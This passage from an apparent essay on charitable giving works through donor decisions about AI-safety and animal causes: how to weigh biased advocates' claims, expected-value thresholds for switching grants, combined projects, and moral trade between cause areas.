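Anyone can invent a biased motive for anyone else. In the discussion of CFAR's new focus, one participant suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the risks because accepting them would mean their own work was dangerous. Another replied that a safety researcher has just as strong a motive to exaggerate, since without the risk they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both explanations are plausible, but a reader can't use either to judge how large the risk is.

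Rejecting every suspicious claim would also waste money. Suppose a donor's usual AI grant does 4 units of good, while a new project would do 12 if the claim that it deserves priority is true and 2 if it is false. The donor should switch if the claim is more than 20% likely to be true. In the last section's example, a persuasive essay from an advocate left that chance at about 10%, while the same essay from a neutral analyst raised it to 31%. The donor should therefore turn down the advocate's project, which would do 3 units on average, but accept the analyst's recommendation, which would do about 5, even though the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

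Even the advocate's essay can justify a closer look. One time in ten, a thorough check would uncover a project that does 8 units more good than the usual grant, so the check is worth up to 0.8 units. A donor who dismisses the essay because its author is biased gives up the chance of finding such a project.

Combined projects can also be good value. Under the earlier assumptions, a project that does 80% as much for animals as the best animal project, and 40% as much for AI as the best AI project, beats any split of a donation between those two. A donor who refused on principle to fund anything with two aims would miss this option.

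Constant scrutiny may also put people off giving. A reader of *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately* cited 2007 work by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic as evidence that people who think analytically about charity can give less overall. If so, a donor who learns to doubt the case for funding the opera may keep the money instead of sending it to a malaria charity.

Lewis did not want his argument to set causes against each other. He thought the best project for one aim would probably be pretty good for another, so people in different fields should mostly approve of each other's work. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that the largest shared benefits may come from things every cause needs, such as advice on careers and tax, rather than from the projects themselves.

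Lewis also saw room for moral trade, in which people with different values each do something the other wants. The campaigner who favoured publicity described one such trade. Animal groups know how to press large companies into making promises, and could win stronger safety commitments from AI companies the same way. In return, safety researchers would include animals in their tests of how AI systems behave. Neither side has to believe that its own cause is the best way to serve the other's.
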